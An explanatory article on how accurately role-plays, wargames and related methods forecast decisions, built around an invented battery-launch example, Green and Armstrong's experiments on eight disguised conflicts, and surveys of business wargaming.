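# The accuracy of role-play and wargames for forecasting technological developments

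## What role-play forecasts and wargames are, and how accuracy is measured

In role-plays and wargames, people act as the parties to a situation and make decisions for them. Armed forces use these exercises to test war plans, companies use them to work out how a competitor would respond to a price cut, and law firms use them to try out a defence. To forecast with a role-play, the organiser treats the players' decisions as a prediction of what the real parties will decide. In a wargame, an umpire or a set of rules also determines the consequences of the players' decisions, and the players then have to deal with them. Exercises about a new technology are more difficult because someone has to assume what the technology can do before play begins.

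### One exercise from start to finish

In an invented example, two firms, Arden and Brook, have each developed a home battery that stores twice as much energy as any on sale. A national regulator can approve the batteries, demand more tests or ban them. Arden's managers pay for an exercise to forecast whether the batteries will reach the shops this year.

The organiser first writes the scenario, which is the situation, assumptions and starting conditions given to every player. It covers the firms' finances, their past quarrels with the regulator and a rumour of a fire at a test site. One line reads, "Both batteries will pass their factory tests by March." The scenario ends with four possible outcomes for the year: both firms sell, one sells alone, both wait for a new safety standard, or the regulator forbids the product. In *Role Playing*, a guide to forecasting with the method, Armstrong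 (2001) advises listing the possible decisions where they are obvious and keeping the description to about a page, because players will not retain much more.

Six people play, two for each party. They read their roles before the scenario because, in an experiment Armstrong describes, the order of reading changed the outcome of a legal dispute. Arden then announces a June launch. Brook quietly asks the regulator for a compulsory standard that would take Arden months to meet. The regulator opens a consultation and declines to say how long it will last.

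An umpire then decides the results of the players' moves, which is called adjudication. Umpires can use judgement, fixed rules, dice or a computer model. In this game, the umpire rules that Arden takes 4,000 advance orders, then rolls a die to decide whether a test unit catches fire. Only a one would mean a fire, and the umpire rolls a five. The players learn the results and move again. After three rounds, Arden abandons its June date and both firms agree to wait for the standard.

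One complete playing like this is called a run. The organiser holds four more with new players, and in four of the five runs both firms end up waiting. Armstrong's rule is to use the share of runs that end in an outcome as the forecast probability of that outcome, so four strikes in five sessions would give an 80% chance of a strike. Arden's managers therefore receive a forecast of an 80% chance that both firms will wait. But five runs is a small sample. Even if each run had only a 50% chance of ending with both firms waiting, four or more of the five would end that way about 19% of the time. Armstrong suggests around ten sessions, half with one description of the situation and half with another, and more if the answers diverge.

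### Neighbouring methods

If the six people instead negotiated until they settled, with no umpire, orders or die, the exercise would be what the forecasting researcher Kesten Green calls simulated interaction. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, describes it as role-playing in which participants act out the dealings between the parties to a conflict. The players' final decision is used as the forecast.

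Arden's strategy director could instead work alone and imagine how the regulator sees things. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, named this practice and treated it as a separate method because advisers recommend it so often. With nobody playing the other roles, she has to imagine Brook's secret request, the regulator's response to it, and Brook's response to that. Armstrong argues for acting out the situation because uncertainty grows quickly along such a chain. If she just reads the description and picks the likeliest ending, without imagining the roles, she is using unaided judgement, the usual benchmark for the other methods.

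A tabletop exercise usually lasts a few hours. A facilitator presents the scenario in stages, and the participants, in role, discuss what they would do. Not all of these exercises are games. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) distinguishes seminar games, in which players make decisions and face the consequences, from structured discussions, in which they only talk. Practitioners disparagingly call a discussion presented as a game a BOGSAT ("bunch of guys sitting around a table"), and GIDS (2021), a German defence institute, complains that many so-called wargames are little more than that.

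What gets labelled a wargame finding matters for accuracy. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) describes a military organisation that pooled the findings of many games and gave more weight to those that came up most often. The findings were comments from senior experts, who tended to attend one game after another and make much the same remarks at each, so the agreement between games came partly from the same people repeating themselves.

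In a rule-bound wargame, written rules determine the results. For the battery exercise, the umpire might simply look up in a table how many orders each launch date brings in and how much each month's delay costs. Rubel is more willing to draw lessons from the outcome of such a game than from one in which umpires steer events towards what the sponsor needs to see. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* counts both rule-bound and freely judged games as wargames, provided that people make decisions, meet resistance, learn the consequences and have to respond to them.

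Scenario planners write several contrasting futures (the standard comes early, a fire frightens buyers, a cheaper battery arrives from abroad) and ask, without using players, how Arden's strategy would fare in each. In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), the operations analyst John Hanley lists scenario planning among the ways of building a simulated world for people to experiment in, which is roughly how game designers use it.

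The modern wargame comes from Prussia. The officer von Reiswitz and his son devised a Kriegsspiel, literally "war game", to represent tactical manoeuvres. In 1824 they demonstrated it to the chief of the general staff, General von Müffling, who introduced it to the army. The classic form uses three tables, one for each side and one for the umpires, so that each side knows only what its scouts would. Other armies copied it. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, military gaming peaked between the world wars and during the second, then declined, partly because operations research had become so well regarded. The Cold War produced a different kind of game. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies wargames at the Hoover Institution, describes the American Sigma series of 1962 to 1967, in which senior officials played out policy on Vietnam. Diplomacy, intelligence and economics counted for as much as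 the fighting in these games, which the organisers called political-military games. They warned in their reports that they were not testing an operational campaign.

### Three things an exercise might forecast

If Arden's managers finish the exercise believing that two working batteries will sit in warehouses this year while some 4,000 customers wait, they have accepted three forecasts, each from a different source. The players decided to wait, the umpire supplied the figure of 4,000 customers, and the organiser had written before anyone arrived that the batteries would work.

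The players' behaviour provides some evidence about decisions, because the real parties may act as the players did under pressure from other people. Evidence about the consequences of those decisions is only as good as the umpire's knowledge or the rules. Play provides almost no evidence about a technology's capability or timing, because the scenario's writers have already assumed both. Arden's players could double the research budget to get the battery sooner, but the umpire would then have to decide how much sooner, and that ruling would be another assumption about the technology.

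A 1905 British Army wargame about a war between Germany and France included forecasts of the first two targets. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, Major General Grierson's game anticipated Germany's Schlieffen plan, which is a forecast of a decision. The game also had the British convoy taking 34 days to cross the Channel, rather than the seven the Admiralty had planned, which is a forecast of a consequence. Getting one forecast right would not show that the other was right, and neither would show whether the same umpires could have predicted when a new weapon would work.

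### Keeping score

The simplest measure is the share of forecasts that turn out correct. If an organiser runs exercises on ten disputes, and the most common ending for each dispute matches the real one in six of them, the share correct is 60%. That figure means little without the chance rate, which is the share someone would expect to get right by picking blindly from the listed outcomes. The chance rate is 25% when there are four outcomes. Across the eight real conflicts that Green used, it ranged from 17% to 33% and averaged 28%. It depends on how many outcomes the researcher lists, so adding two absurd endings to a list of four lowers it from 25% to 17% without making the question any harder.

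To compare two methods, researchers often report the error reduction:

error reduction = (errors of A − errors of B) / errors of A

If 40% of forecasts from unaided judgement are right and 70% of those from role-play are, the error rates are 60% and 30%, so role-play reduces errors by (60 − 30) / 60, or 50%. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% also halves the errors, so an error reduction needs to be reported with the starting accuracy.

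Unlike these two measures, the Brier score accounts for a forecaster's confidence. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over all forecasts. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Suppose two forecasters each answer ten questions, and eight of the events occur. The one who says 80% every time scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16, while the one who says 100% every time scores 0.20. Both are right on 80% of the questions, but the second has a worse Brier score because they were too confident.

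### When the assumption does the damage

The 80% that Arden's managers received is a conditional forecast. It holds if both batteries pass their tests by March. The chance of an outcome overall depends on every scenario that might come about:

P(outcome) = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(outcome given scenario)

The scenarios must not overlap, and between them they must cover everything that could happen.

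Let the players be exactly right: if the batteries pass, the chance that the year ends with both firms waiting for the standard really is 80%. Suppose also that the chance of passing by March is only 30%, and that if the batteries fail, the firms go back to the laboratory and the chance of that ending is 5%. Then

P(both wait) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275

A manager who reports the exercise's result as an 80% probability is off by more than fifty percentage points, though the players are not at fault. On average, that forecast would get a Brier score of 0.475, nearly twice the 0.25 for a forecast of 50% (lower is better). Running the exercise more times would not reduce the error, because every run starts from the same sentence about March.

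Conditional forecasts can also be impossible to score. If the batteries fail their tests, neither Arden's managers nor the organiser can fairly say whether the role-play forecast was accurate. Exercises built on several assumptions will often have this problem, because at least one of the assumptions turns out to be false.

### The dispute over prediction

Many people who run wargames would object to scoring them at all. The UK Ministry of Defence states that wargames "are not predictive". It says a game can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable, and that anyone who relies on a single run may learn a false lesson. NATO Allied Command Transformation repeats this warning. Schneider has written that war games "are not crystal balls", which the hobby blog Rocky Mountain Navy quotes and calls glib in *Wargame SITREP 230322 N5/N7 Plans/Design* (2023). On this view, the purpose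 of a game is insight or preparation. The US Army War College's War Room (2020) describes it as equipping analysts and practitioners for an uncertain future, and a War on the Rocks article compares demands for more data-driven games to faulting a historian for not running regressions.

This has shaped how practitioners define a good game. Downes-Martin and colleagues, a working group of experienced wargamers, called a game valid if its objectives suited gaming, the players kept to the design, the reporting was honest and the sponsor accepted it. They called it useful if stakeholders acted on it with an observable effect on national security and the participants gained something. They admitted that these definitions were insufficient. A game could meet both even if all its results proved wrong. Downes-Martin's own paper for the group defines usefulness more strictly, as raising the chance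 that a decision achieves its aims, and calls a game "malign" if it persuades a capable leader into a worse decision. Telling useful games from malign ones seems to require checking whether cause and effect worked the same way outside the game as inside it.

Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, argues that since most games look to the future, the predictive value of what they teach is critical, though he expects veteran gamers to "cry foul". Knowledge helps a commander choose between options only if it is accurate about where each option leads. He doesn't claim that a game can predict how a war will go, because too many accidents are outside anyone's control. He calls what games teach "indicative", by which he means possibilities and links between causes and effects. This looks much like a conditional forecast without the probability. *Why the U.S. Military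 Must Get Creative About War Games*, in World Politics Review, argues that planners have to predict, however badly they do it, because new military concepts and technologies take so long to develop.

Hanley thinks no method will predict a single outcome when opponents choose independently and nobody fully understands the problem, but that games have a record of exposing courses of action that cannot work. Predicting that a plan will fail is still forecasting, and is often easier than predicting what will happen.

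The official doctrine is not entirely consistent. The handbook that calls wargames unpredictive also praises Grierson's game for its foresight, and cites Green's research as evidence that role play predicts the outcomes of human conflicts better than experts or game theory do. It mistakenly lists simulated interaction, which was the role play itself, among the methods that role play beat. Curry (2020), in *Professional wargaming*, reviewed declassified games from the British War Office rules of 1896 to recent ones about Ukraine and found significant errors. He takes these as a warning against confidence in the games' predictions, but still considers such games invaluable.

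The objection to single runs is right, but only because one run is a small sample. The Ministry itself says that several games with different players and starting conditions support firmer conclusions. The argument that games are for preparation is stronger, since a crew can train well on a storm that never comes. A training game should be judged by what the players can do afterwards. But when Arden's managers cancel the June production shift because of what thirty people did over five runs of a game, they are risking money on a forecast, whatever the organiser's disclaimer says.

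Officials have also read games this way. Schneider recounts in the Hoover Institution's *Games People Play* that in the first of the 1964 Sigma games, the United States failed to beat the Vietcong and entered a war of many years with more than 500,000 troops. Advocates of strategic bombing, including the Air Force general Curtis LeMay, disputed the accuracy of this result, complaining that the umpires had not adjudicated the bombing properly.

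## Acting out a conflict to predict what the parties will decide

The most direct way to test role-play as a forecasting method is to disguise a real conflict, have people act it out, and compare their decision with what the real parties did. In 1987 Armstrong published tests of this kind on three conflicts, and Green began adding to them in 2002. The tests have no umpire to rule on the effects of a decision, so they provide evidence only about what people will decide.

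In these tests, people acting out a conflict predicted the real decision 62% of the time, compared with 31% for game theorists, who analyse strategic choices mathematically. The evidence is limited to eight conflicts and the work of two researchers.

### One dispute, 22 groups

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) used what he called the Nurses Dispute, a pay dispute at a government-owned health service in New Zealand. Management had offered the nurses a 5% rise with no new contract for two years. The nurses wanted 7% for one year, which intensive care nurses had already obtained, and they had just held a 16-hour strike. Green interviewed both sides and wrote an account that stopped the day after the strike, when talks were about to resume.

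Each player first received a sheet describing one of five people: the chief executive, her negotiator, a union organiser, a nurse on the negotiating team or a mediator. The chief executive, for example, had trained as a nurse but would be judged partly on her budget. After taking on their roles, the players read the account of the dispute. They then formed groups with one player for each role, put on name badges and introduced themselves in character.

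The two sides arranged their own meetings and could talk privately in between. If they hadn't agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator, a rule Green used to imitate a new employment law. The players could improvise as long as they stayed in character and kept to the facts. They knew from the start that they would have to match their group's decision to one of three listed outcomes: the nurses got roughly what they demanded, the nurses accepted roughly what management had offered, or the two sides compromised. If a group ran out of time, its members wrote down what they thought it would have decided.

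The student groups typically took between 45 minutes and an hour. Of the 22 groups, 18 (82%) chose the compromise that the real negotiators reached, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

Of the 110 players, 100 were students, most of whom Green recruited by offering NZ$25. The other ten had relevant experience as union negotiators, managers or mediators. Their two groups argued for an hour and a half without reaching an agreement, then both picked the compromise as the likely ending. Green's rule counts such an answer as a forecast, which is reasonable, although predicting that their game would end in a compromise isn't quite the same as agreeing to one during play.

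This was also one of the easier disputes to predict. In the data Green later pooled, 64% of the students who only read about it picked the compromise. A compromise could also mean many different settlements, so a negotiator who knew the parties would compromise still wouldn't know what to offer.

### Results for eight conflicts

Green published the fullest set of results in 2005, after adding three new conflicts to five earlier ones. The descriptions disguised most of the conflicts. Iraq and Syria, for instance, became Deltaland and Midistan. Green left out the answers of anyone who recognized the real conflict. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

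| Conflict | Chance | Students who only read about it | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' Protest: Dutch artists occupy a museum room to demand more state support | 17 | 5 (60) | 6 (17) | 29 (14) |
| 55% Pay Plan: American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 (38) | 29 (17) | 60 (10) |
| Distribution Channel: an appliance maker tries to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 (68) | 23 (13) | 75 (12) |
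| Telco Takeover: a phone company makes a hostile bid for a smaller one | 25 | 29 (34) | 0 (7) | 40 (10) |
| Zenith Investment: a steel company considers buying new plants | 33 | 35 (43) | 22 (18) | 59 (17) |
| Personal Grievance: an employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 (31) | 43 (7) | 60 (10) |
| Water Dispute: Iraq and Syria quarrel over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 (35) | 75 (8) | 90 (10) |
| Nurses Dispute | 33 | 64 (45) | 50 (14) | 82 (22) |
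| Average | 28 | 31 (354) | 31 (101) | 62 (105) |

The role-players' forecasts were more accurate than the game theorists' in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about once in 256 times. Role-play reduced errors by 24% to 68% compared with the game theorists' forecasts, depending on the conflict, and by 47% on average.

Few people expect novices acting out a conflict to predict its outcome better than game theorists. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong told their audiences how accurate random guessing would be and asked them to estimate the accuracy of each method. The median guesses of the 77 people who gave usable answers were 30% for novices who only read about a conflict, 40% for novices who acted it out, and 50% for game theorists. These guesses were about right for the readers, too low for the role-players and much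 too high for the game theorists. Managers at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, ignored a role-play of their own market for a similar reason and regretted it.

The Zenith case, based on a decision by British Steel, suggests where the gap might come from. The company's planners had calculated that the new plants would produce at a higher cost than conventional ones, and that the company could meet nearly all the demand it expected without them. More than half of the game theorists predicted that it would buy none. But the chairman wanted two, and ten of the 17 role-playing groups bought two, as British Steel did. The difference might be that whoever played the ambitious young planner had to decide whether to tell the chairman he was wrong, while the game theorists only read about what he wanted. Green doesn't report what was said in the meetings, though, so this is only a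 guess.

The 62% is a rough figure. Several conflicts had only ten groups, so a result of 60% means six groups out of ten. Even if the eight conflicts had been a random sample, which they weren't, the average would have a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

Accuracy also fell as the list of possible decisions got longer. Role-players averaged about 76% in the four conflicts where a guess had a one-in-three chance of being right, 53% in the three with four options, and 29% in the one with six. Guessing also gets less accurate as options are added, so role-play may still help when there are many. But an organiser who lists ten possible decisions shouldn't expect 62% accuracy.

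### Near misses and repeated runs

In the Artists' Protest, the government gave in, relaxing the rules for joining its support programme and letting artists stay in it indefinitely. Only four of the 14 groups predicted this, but nine others predicted that the government would extend the programme to two or three years, in some cases with easier entry too. Planning for a partial concession would have left a minister better prepared than planning for none.

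To give credit for near misses, Green asked five people to read what had happened in each conflict and rate every option on the lists, from 0 to 10, for how useful it would have been as a forecast. The role-players' forecasts averaged 6.6 and the game theorists' 4.3, while picking at random would have scored 4.1. The raters agreed only modestly. In three of the conflicts, including the Nurses Dispute, most raters thought that no option fully matched the real outcome, so which forecasts count as correct is partly a matter of opinion.

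An organiser with ten groups can combine their decisions into one forecast. Green used the most common decision for each conflict, which was right for all of the eight except the Artists' Protest. The game theorists' most common forecast was right for three.

Taking the most common decision across several runs works when the right decision is likelier than any other single decision, even if most groups get it wrong. In the Telco Takeover, only 40% of groups chose the right decision, but it was still the most common. If each run has a 60% chance of ending in the right decision and a 20% chance of ending in each of two wrong ones, the right decision will be the outright winner in about 86% of sets of ten independent runs. But if players are drawn to a wrong decision, more runs will make the organiser more confident in it.

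Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, recalls a dispute over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. Unaided judgement put the chance that the contract would be cancelled at 12%, and role-play put it at 42%. The contract was cancelled. Both methods were wrong if we count only the ending each predicted most often, but role-play did better on the Brier score, with 0.34 against 0.77 for unaided judgement (lower is better). Armstrong points out that cancellation was costly for both sides, and that a 42% risk would have justified taking steps to avoid it. An organiser who reported only the most common decision would have left out that risk.

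Role-plays are cheap to repeat once someone has written the description of the conflict. Green estimated that an experienced person might need 40 hours to write a good description, and that ten role-plays with six students each would cost as much as another ten hours of an expert's time.

### Acting compared with imagining

In their study of role thinking, Green and Armstrong tested whether the role-players did well simply because they had thought about how each side saw the conflict. They asked 27 naval postgraduates, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students to predict decisions in nine conflicts by role thinking alone. The naval postgraduates were right 31% of the time and the students 33%, compared with 28% expected by chance. When groups of novices acted out the same nine conflicts, 60% of their decisions matched the real ones.

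The benefit of role-play appears to come from acting out the roles. Being told to imagine another person's position barely helps, and knowing the roles doesn't seem to help either. In an earlier experiment by Armstrong and Hutcherson, readers who received the role descriptions were no more accurate than readers who didn't.

It is harder to say which part of role-playing gives it an advantage over role thinking. A role-play forecast takes a group of people up to about an hour, and each person argues for one side. The advantage could come from the extra time, the extra people, the partisanship or the need to respond to opponents.

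There is a little evidence that extra time and extra people don't make forecasts more accurate. Game theorists who spent 40 minutes or more on a forecast were right 30% of the time, compared with 34% for those who spent less. In a study of forecasting from analogies, described below, experts who discussed a conflict with colleagues did no better than those who worked alone. Neither comparison involved role-play, so extra time or people might still help there.

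Partisanship looks like a more promising explanation. Green cites an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which everyone read the same legal case, half expecting to represent the complainant and half the defendant. The two groups disagreed about what a fair judgment would be, each favouring its own side. People in real disputes are biased in this way too. A player with one role can pick up the bias and then face someone with the opposite one, whereas a fair-minded reader may expect the parties to be equally reasonable.

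One of Armstrong's older cases suggests that role-play can improve forecasts even when nobody plays an opponent. In Panalba, the players were all board members of a drug company deciding what to do about one of its products, and nobody represented the consumers or the regulator. The role-players were right 76% of the time, compared with 34% for people who only read about the case. Much of the benefit can therefore come from holding a position and having to decide with colleagues. To separate these two causes, researchers would need to have some people decide alone in a single role and others negotiate without roles.

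### Experts, and a better way to use them

Experience made little difference to accuracy in any of these studies. Game theorists with less than five years' experience were right 38% of the time, and those with more, 29%. In their 2004 working paper *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong found that highly experienced experts were no more accurate than less experienced ones. They also asked novices to imagine 100 similar situations and estimate how often each decision would occur, which might have made them think about base rates, but this didn't improve their forecasts.

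The role-players' backgrounds may not matter much either. Armstrong advises choosing players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent. In one Zenith session, Green gave the chairman's role to students who considered themselves natural leaders and the financial and planning roles to those who were good with numbers. Five of those eight groups were right, compared with five of the nine groups whose roles were assigned randomly. The samples are too small to show that casting is unimportant, but the results suggest that students can produce useful forecasts, at least for disputes that two pages of text can explain.

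Experts forecast more accurately when they are asked to use their experience systematically. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked experts to list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each was, and say which of the possible decisions its outcome matched. The researchers then used the outcome of the most similar conflict as the forecast, even if the expert expected a different one. These forecasts were right 46% of the time across the same eight conflicts, compared with 32% for experts using unaided judgement.

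The experts tended to make predictions that contradicted the analogies they had just supplied. In the 22 cases where they did this, they were right 25% of the time, while the mechanical rule would have been right 45% of the time.

Experts who could think of at least two analogies, and had direct experience of the closest one, reached 60% accuracy. This is about as good as role-play, but the figure comes from only 23 forecasts. The overall gain from analogies also depends on the rule used to turn them into forecasts. Green and Armstrong had chosen their rule in advance, but when they tried four others on the same analogies, accuracy was only 39% or 40%. Role-play was more accurate than the analogies in seven of the eight conflicts and two percentage points less accurate in the Water Dispute.

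Analogies also depend on precedents, and in nearly a third of the cases where the researchers asked for analogies, the expert couldn't think of any. Role-play needs only a description of the present conflict that is good enough for people to act out.

### Objections

According to Green, both Goodwin and Erev et al. suggested in commentaries on his 2002 article that game theorists might predict some types of conflict better than others. He therefore looked for types that game theorists had already tried to predict, such as struggles over shared resources and responses to a new competitor, and chose three new conflicts of those types.

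The commentators had a point, because the game theorists' accuracy rose from 26% on the five earlier conflicts to 39% on the new ones. But their accuracy varied widely between conflicts. They did very well on the Water Dispute, while none of the seven who tried the Telco Takeover foresaw that the bidder would buy only the mobile phone business, a deal it had previously turned down. The role-players scored 63% on the new conflicts, almost the same as before.

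Eight conflicts is still a small number. Armstrong checked whether one unusual case explained the result by leaving out each of the five earlier conflicts in turn. Role-play's error reduction compared with game theorists stayed between 42% and 54%. He and Green also found that the benefit was about the same for easy conflicts as for hard ones, so they probably hadn't chosen too many cases where ordinary judgement fails. These checks can't show whether the eight conflicts resemble the next one a manager will face. Green admits that he can't demonstrate that they do, and that he may have favoured conflicts with plenty of information.

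#### The missing case and the changed score

Green's original study covered six conflicts, including Panalba. Armstrong argued for excluding Panalba because the opposing parties never met, and Green agreed. Armstrong had a principled reason, since he had already written that role-play suits situations with interaction. But he applied it after seeing the results, and Panalba was the only conflict in which the game theorists were the most accurate, at 84%.

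With Panalba included, game theorists averaged 37% in the original study, compared with 28% for unaided judgement. Without it, the two were level. Adding Panalba back to the eight conflicts in the table would give averages of about 37% for game theorists, 31% for readers and 63% for role-players. So the claim that game theorists are no better than students who read a description depends on leaving Panalba out, but role-players did better than both groups with or without it.

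Green also changed how he scored the Distribution Channel case. He had originally given full marks for choosing an option that covered two others, one of which was correct. He later gave half marks, which reduced the game theorists' score for that conflict from 31% to 23%. Reversing the change would raise their overall average by one percentage point.

#### Lists written with hindsight

For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers listed the possible decisions after the conflict was over, when they knew which one had to be included. A manager in the middle of a dispute may leave the eventual decision off the list, and then nobody choosing from it can be right. The 62% is therefore probably too high for forecasts of live conflicts.

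It is less clear that hindsight helped role-players more than other forecasters, since they all chose from the same list. For two conflicts, the 55% Pay Plan and the Nurses Dispute, the lists were written before the outcomes. Role-players averaged 71% on these, game theorists 40% and readers 39%. That is reassuring, but it is only two cases. Hindsight could also have affected the descriptions. Green's account of the Telco Takeover, for example, drew partly on an article published after the deal, and a writer who knows the outcome may give more space to the facts that led to it. Green had three experts review the new descriptions before he used them.

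#### Game theorists without game theory

A game-theoretic model lists the choices open to each party and what every combination of choices would be worth to each of them, so that the analyst can work out which choices are consistent with one another. Green conceded in 2005 that he had no evidence that any of the game theorists in his study had built such a model. For the original study he emailed 558 people, nearly all of them specialists, and 21 sent back forecasts. Those 21 were unpaid and spent an average of less than 40 minutes on each conflict.

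Green had asked them to describe how they reached their forecasts, and he had five economics students rate the answers for signs that the writer had applied game theory. The average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Forecasts were right 48% of the time when the answers showed more knowledge of game theory and 33% of the time when they showed less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Six people who declined to take part said that game theory wasn't suitable for the task. Herbert Gintis, a game theorist who commented on the research, told Green that predicting individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at".

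Green argues in his defence that the volunteers knew he was testing game theory and would presumably have used models if they had expected them to help. That is plausible, but busy volunteers helping a stranger might also skip a useful method because it takes too long. His results show how well game theorists forecast when they spend about half an hour on a problem, and don't show how well a carefully built model could do. This matters for ranking role-play against game theory, but doesn't affect role-play's lead over chance or over readers.

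Green (2002) maintained in *Embroiled in a conflict*, his reply to the commentators, that their concerns didn't threaten his conclusion. He added that if game theory can't forecast, other uses of it may be ill founded too.

#### Two enthusiastic researchers

Armstrong and Green ran or supervised nearly all of this work, and both expected role-play to do well. Armstrong wrote in Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's online journal, that he had been in forecasting since 1960 and had never come across such large improvements. He also disclosed that, with the editor's permission, he had told Green the journal would accept the 2002 article if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns from reviewers. The reviewers therefore had less power than usual to stop publication.

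Researchers' hopes can influence the people they study. Armstrong's answer is that participants in experiments care more about looking good than about pleasing the experimenter. A better answer is that the players didn't know what had really happened, so they couldn't have aimed for it even if they had wanted to help. The people who wrote the descriptions usually did know, so it would be valuable for someone with no stake in the method to choose the conflicts and describe them before they are resolved.

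None of the experiments from 1987 to 2011 is an independent replication. Armstrong called for a replication by someone who believed in game theory, and Green said that one would be valuable. In 2005, Green reported that he could find no research comparing reasonable methods of predicting decisions in conflicts except his own and Armstrong's. The two of them also conducted the later study of role thinking.

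## Role-play in companies: sales forecasts and competitors' moves

Companies use role-play in two ways. Managers play their competitors to predict what those competitors will do, and people playing department heads try to agree on a sales forecast. Nearly everything written about how well role-play predicts competitors' moves comes from anecdotes and from people who run or attend the exercises. In experiments on sales forecasting, researchers found that roles can push individual estimates up or down by about 9%, without clearly making the group's final forecast more or less accurate.

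### Foreseeing a competitor's move

A rival's response can affect a company's market share as much as the company's own actions. *Forecasting Methods for Marketing* (Armstrong, Brodie and McIntyre, 1987) describes a simple model in which a brand's market share equals its marketing effort divided by the total effort of all brands. If effort is measured by spending, a firm that spends $4 million against its rivals' $6 million gets 40% of the market. If the rivals respond by doubling their spending, it gets 25%. Yet most of the market-share research the paper reviewed treated competitors' actions as known.

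Contact Energy had to predict its competitors' actions in 1999. Three years earlier, the New Zealand government had transferred some of the assets of its monopoly electricity generator to Contact, a new private company. The government then split the rest of the monopoly into three companies. Contact wanted to know how the companies in the wholesale market would behave after this split, so its executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations.

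Toby Stevenson, Contact's general manager of electricity trading, told Green in December 2000 that the executives had ignored how they behaved in the simulations because it was so different from how they thought companies would and should behave. They then turned to game theory, which didn't help. Stevenson said that the role-play had "already foretold the future" and that ignoring it had hurt the company.

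The executives presumably knew no more about electricity during the game than they did at their desks. If Stevenson was right, trading against one another brought out behaviour they hadn't predicted by thinking about the market. That would fit Green and Armstrong's finding that acting out a conflict works better than imagining it.

But one remembered success is weak evidence. Stevenson judged the role-play after he knew how the market had turned out, and people who know the outcome tend to remember a forecast as more accurate than it was. Green doesn't report what the players did, what the real generators did or whether anyone wrote down a prediction, so nobody else can check how closely the role-play matched the market. Companies also have little reason to talk about role-plays that failed. If 40 companies each ran a role-play that was no more accurate than picking at random from four possible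 outcomes, about ten would still have predicted the right one.

Few companies used role-play to predict competitors' actions in the 1980s. Armstrong and colleagues surveyed members of the International Institute of Forecasters about the methods their organisations used. Of the 59 practitioners who gave usable answers, 85% said their organisation relied on expert opinion, 22% said it asked the competitor, 8% named game theory, and 7%, or about four people, named role-play. The researchers also asked experts at two conferences which methods they preferred. Eleven of the 18 forecasting experts chose role-play, compared with three of the 15 marketing experts.

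These figures are old and come from people interested enough in forecasting to join a professional institute, so they are weak evidence about companies in general. The forecasting experts were also more enthusiastic about role-play than the evidence justified. By then, researchers had compared role-play with unaided opinion in seven situations, but none was a conflict between competitors. Green's later Telco Takeover case comes closer, but role-players were right about it only 40% of the time.

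### Business wargames and their satisfied customers

The business wargame is the more elaborate corporate exercise. *The Perception of Business Wargaming Results Among Strategic and Competitive Intelligence Community* (Kowalik, 2021) describes its usual form, in which a company divides its executives into teams that play its competitors. Over three or four rounds, each team works out what its competitor would most likely do. Other teams, playing customers, regulators or shareholders, assess the moves. The participants finish by recommending actions to the company's board.

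Unlike the students in Green's experiments, these players know the industry and use real data about its companies. They also all work for the same company, so if everyone there misunderstands a rival, the team playing that rival probably will too.

Players' competitiveness could cause a different error. The foresight researcher Jan Oliver Schwarz said on a podcast from the software vendor ITONICS that participants want to be on the winning team even when they are playing against their own company. A team determined to win could choose a better move than the real competitor would, because that competitor may be cautious, distracted or badly run.

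No published study seems to have measured how often business wargames are right by recording each team's predictions and comparing them with what the rival later did. Ideally, such a study would also collect forecasts from managers who hadn't played. Researchers have mostly asked people whether they think the games are worthwhile.

In 2017, Kowalik emailed a survey to 12,566 addresses held by a professional association for competitive-intelligence staff, who study rival companies. He received 227 replies, many incomplete, and warns that they aren't representative. Of those who gave an opinion, 86% agreed that wargames generate valuable insights, and 64% thought they were better than other ways of working out how to win in a market. But 99 respondents said they had no practical experience of business wargames.

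Respondents were much less positive when Kowalik asked what percentage of wargames people consider worth the effort when the game ends. Of the 87 who gave a figure, 46 put it below half. Kowalik suspects that the question was faulty, because some benefits only appear later. He may be right, since 55 of the 96 people who compared costs with benefits said that the benefits were greater. He reports no question about whether the rivals did what the players had predicted.

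For *Complementing Scenario Planning to the Strategic Value of Corporate War Gaming*, Azarcon and Grefalde (2026) interviewed 14 middle and senior managers, who praised war games for revealing blind spots and producing contingency plans. Azarcon and Grefalde acknowledge that strong evidence of improved performance is rare. Interviews can't establish whether a manager who leaves a game worried about a new threat has spotted something real or been misled by a colleague's imaginative play.

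Schwarz writes in *business wargaming*, a summary of his own work, that wargaming allows managers to anticipate market dynamics and think like their competitors. Azarcon and Grefalde cite his studies mainly for gains in companies' agility, awareness of their weaknesses and cooperation between departments. These gains don't show that a team can correctly predict what its rival will do.

Some consultants have made stronger claims. A group with its own branded version of wargaming, Dynamic Competitive Simulation, wrote in strategy+business that wargaming has "proven dozens of times" that there is a way to make strategy in a discontinuous world. Their claim is about making strategy rather than predicting rivals' moves, and a count of successes is hard to interpret without a count of failures.

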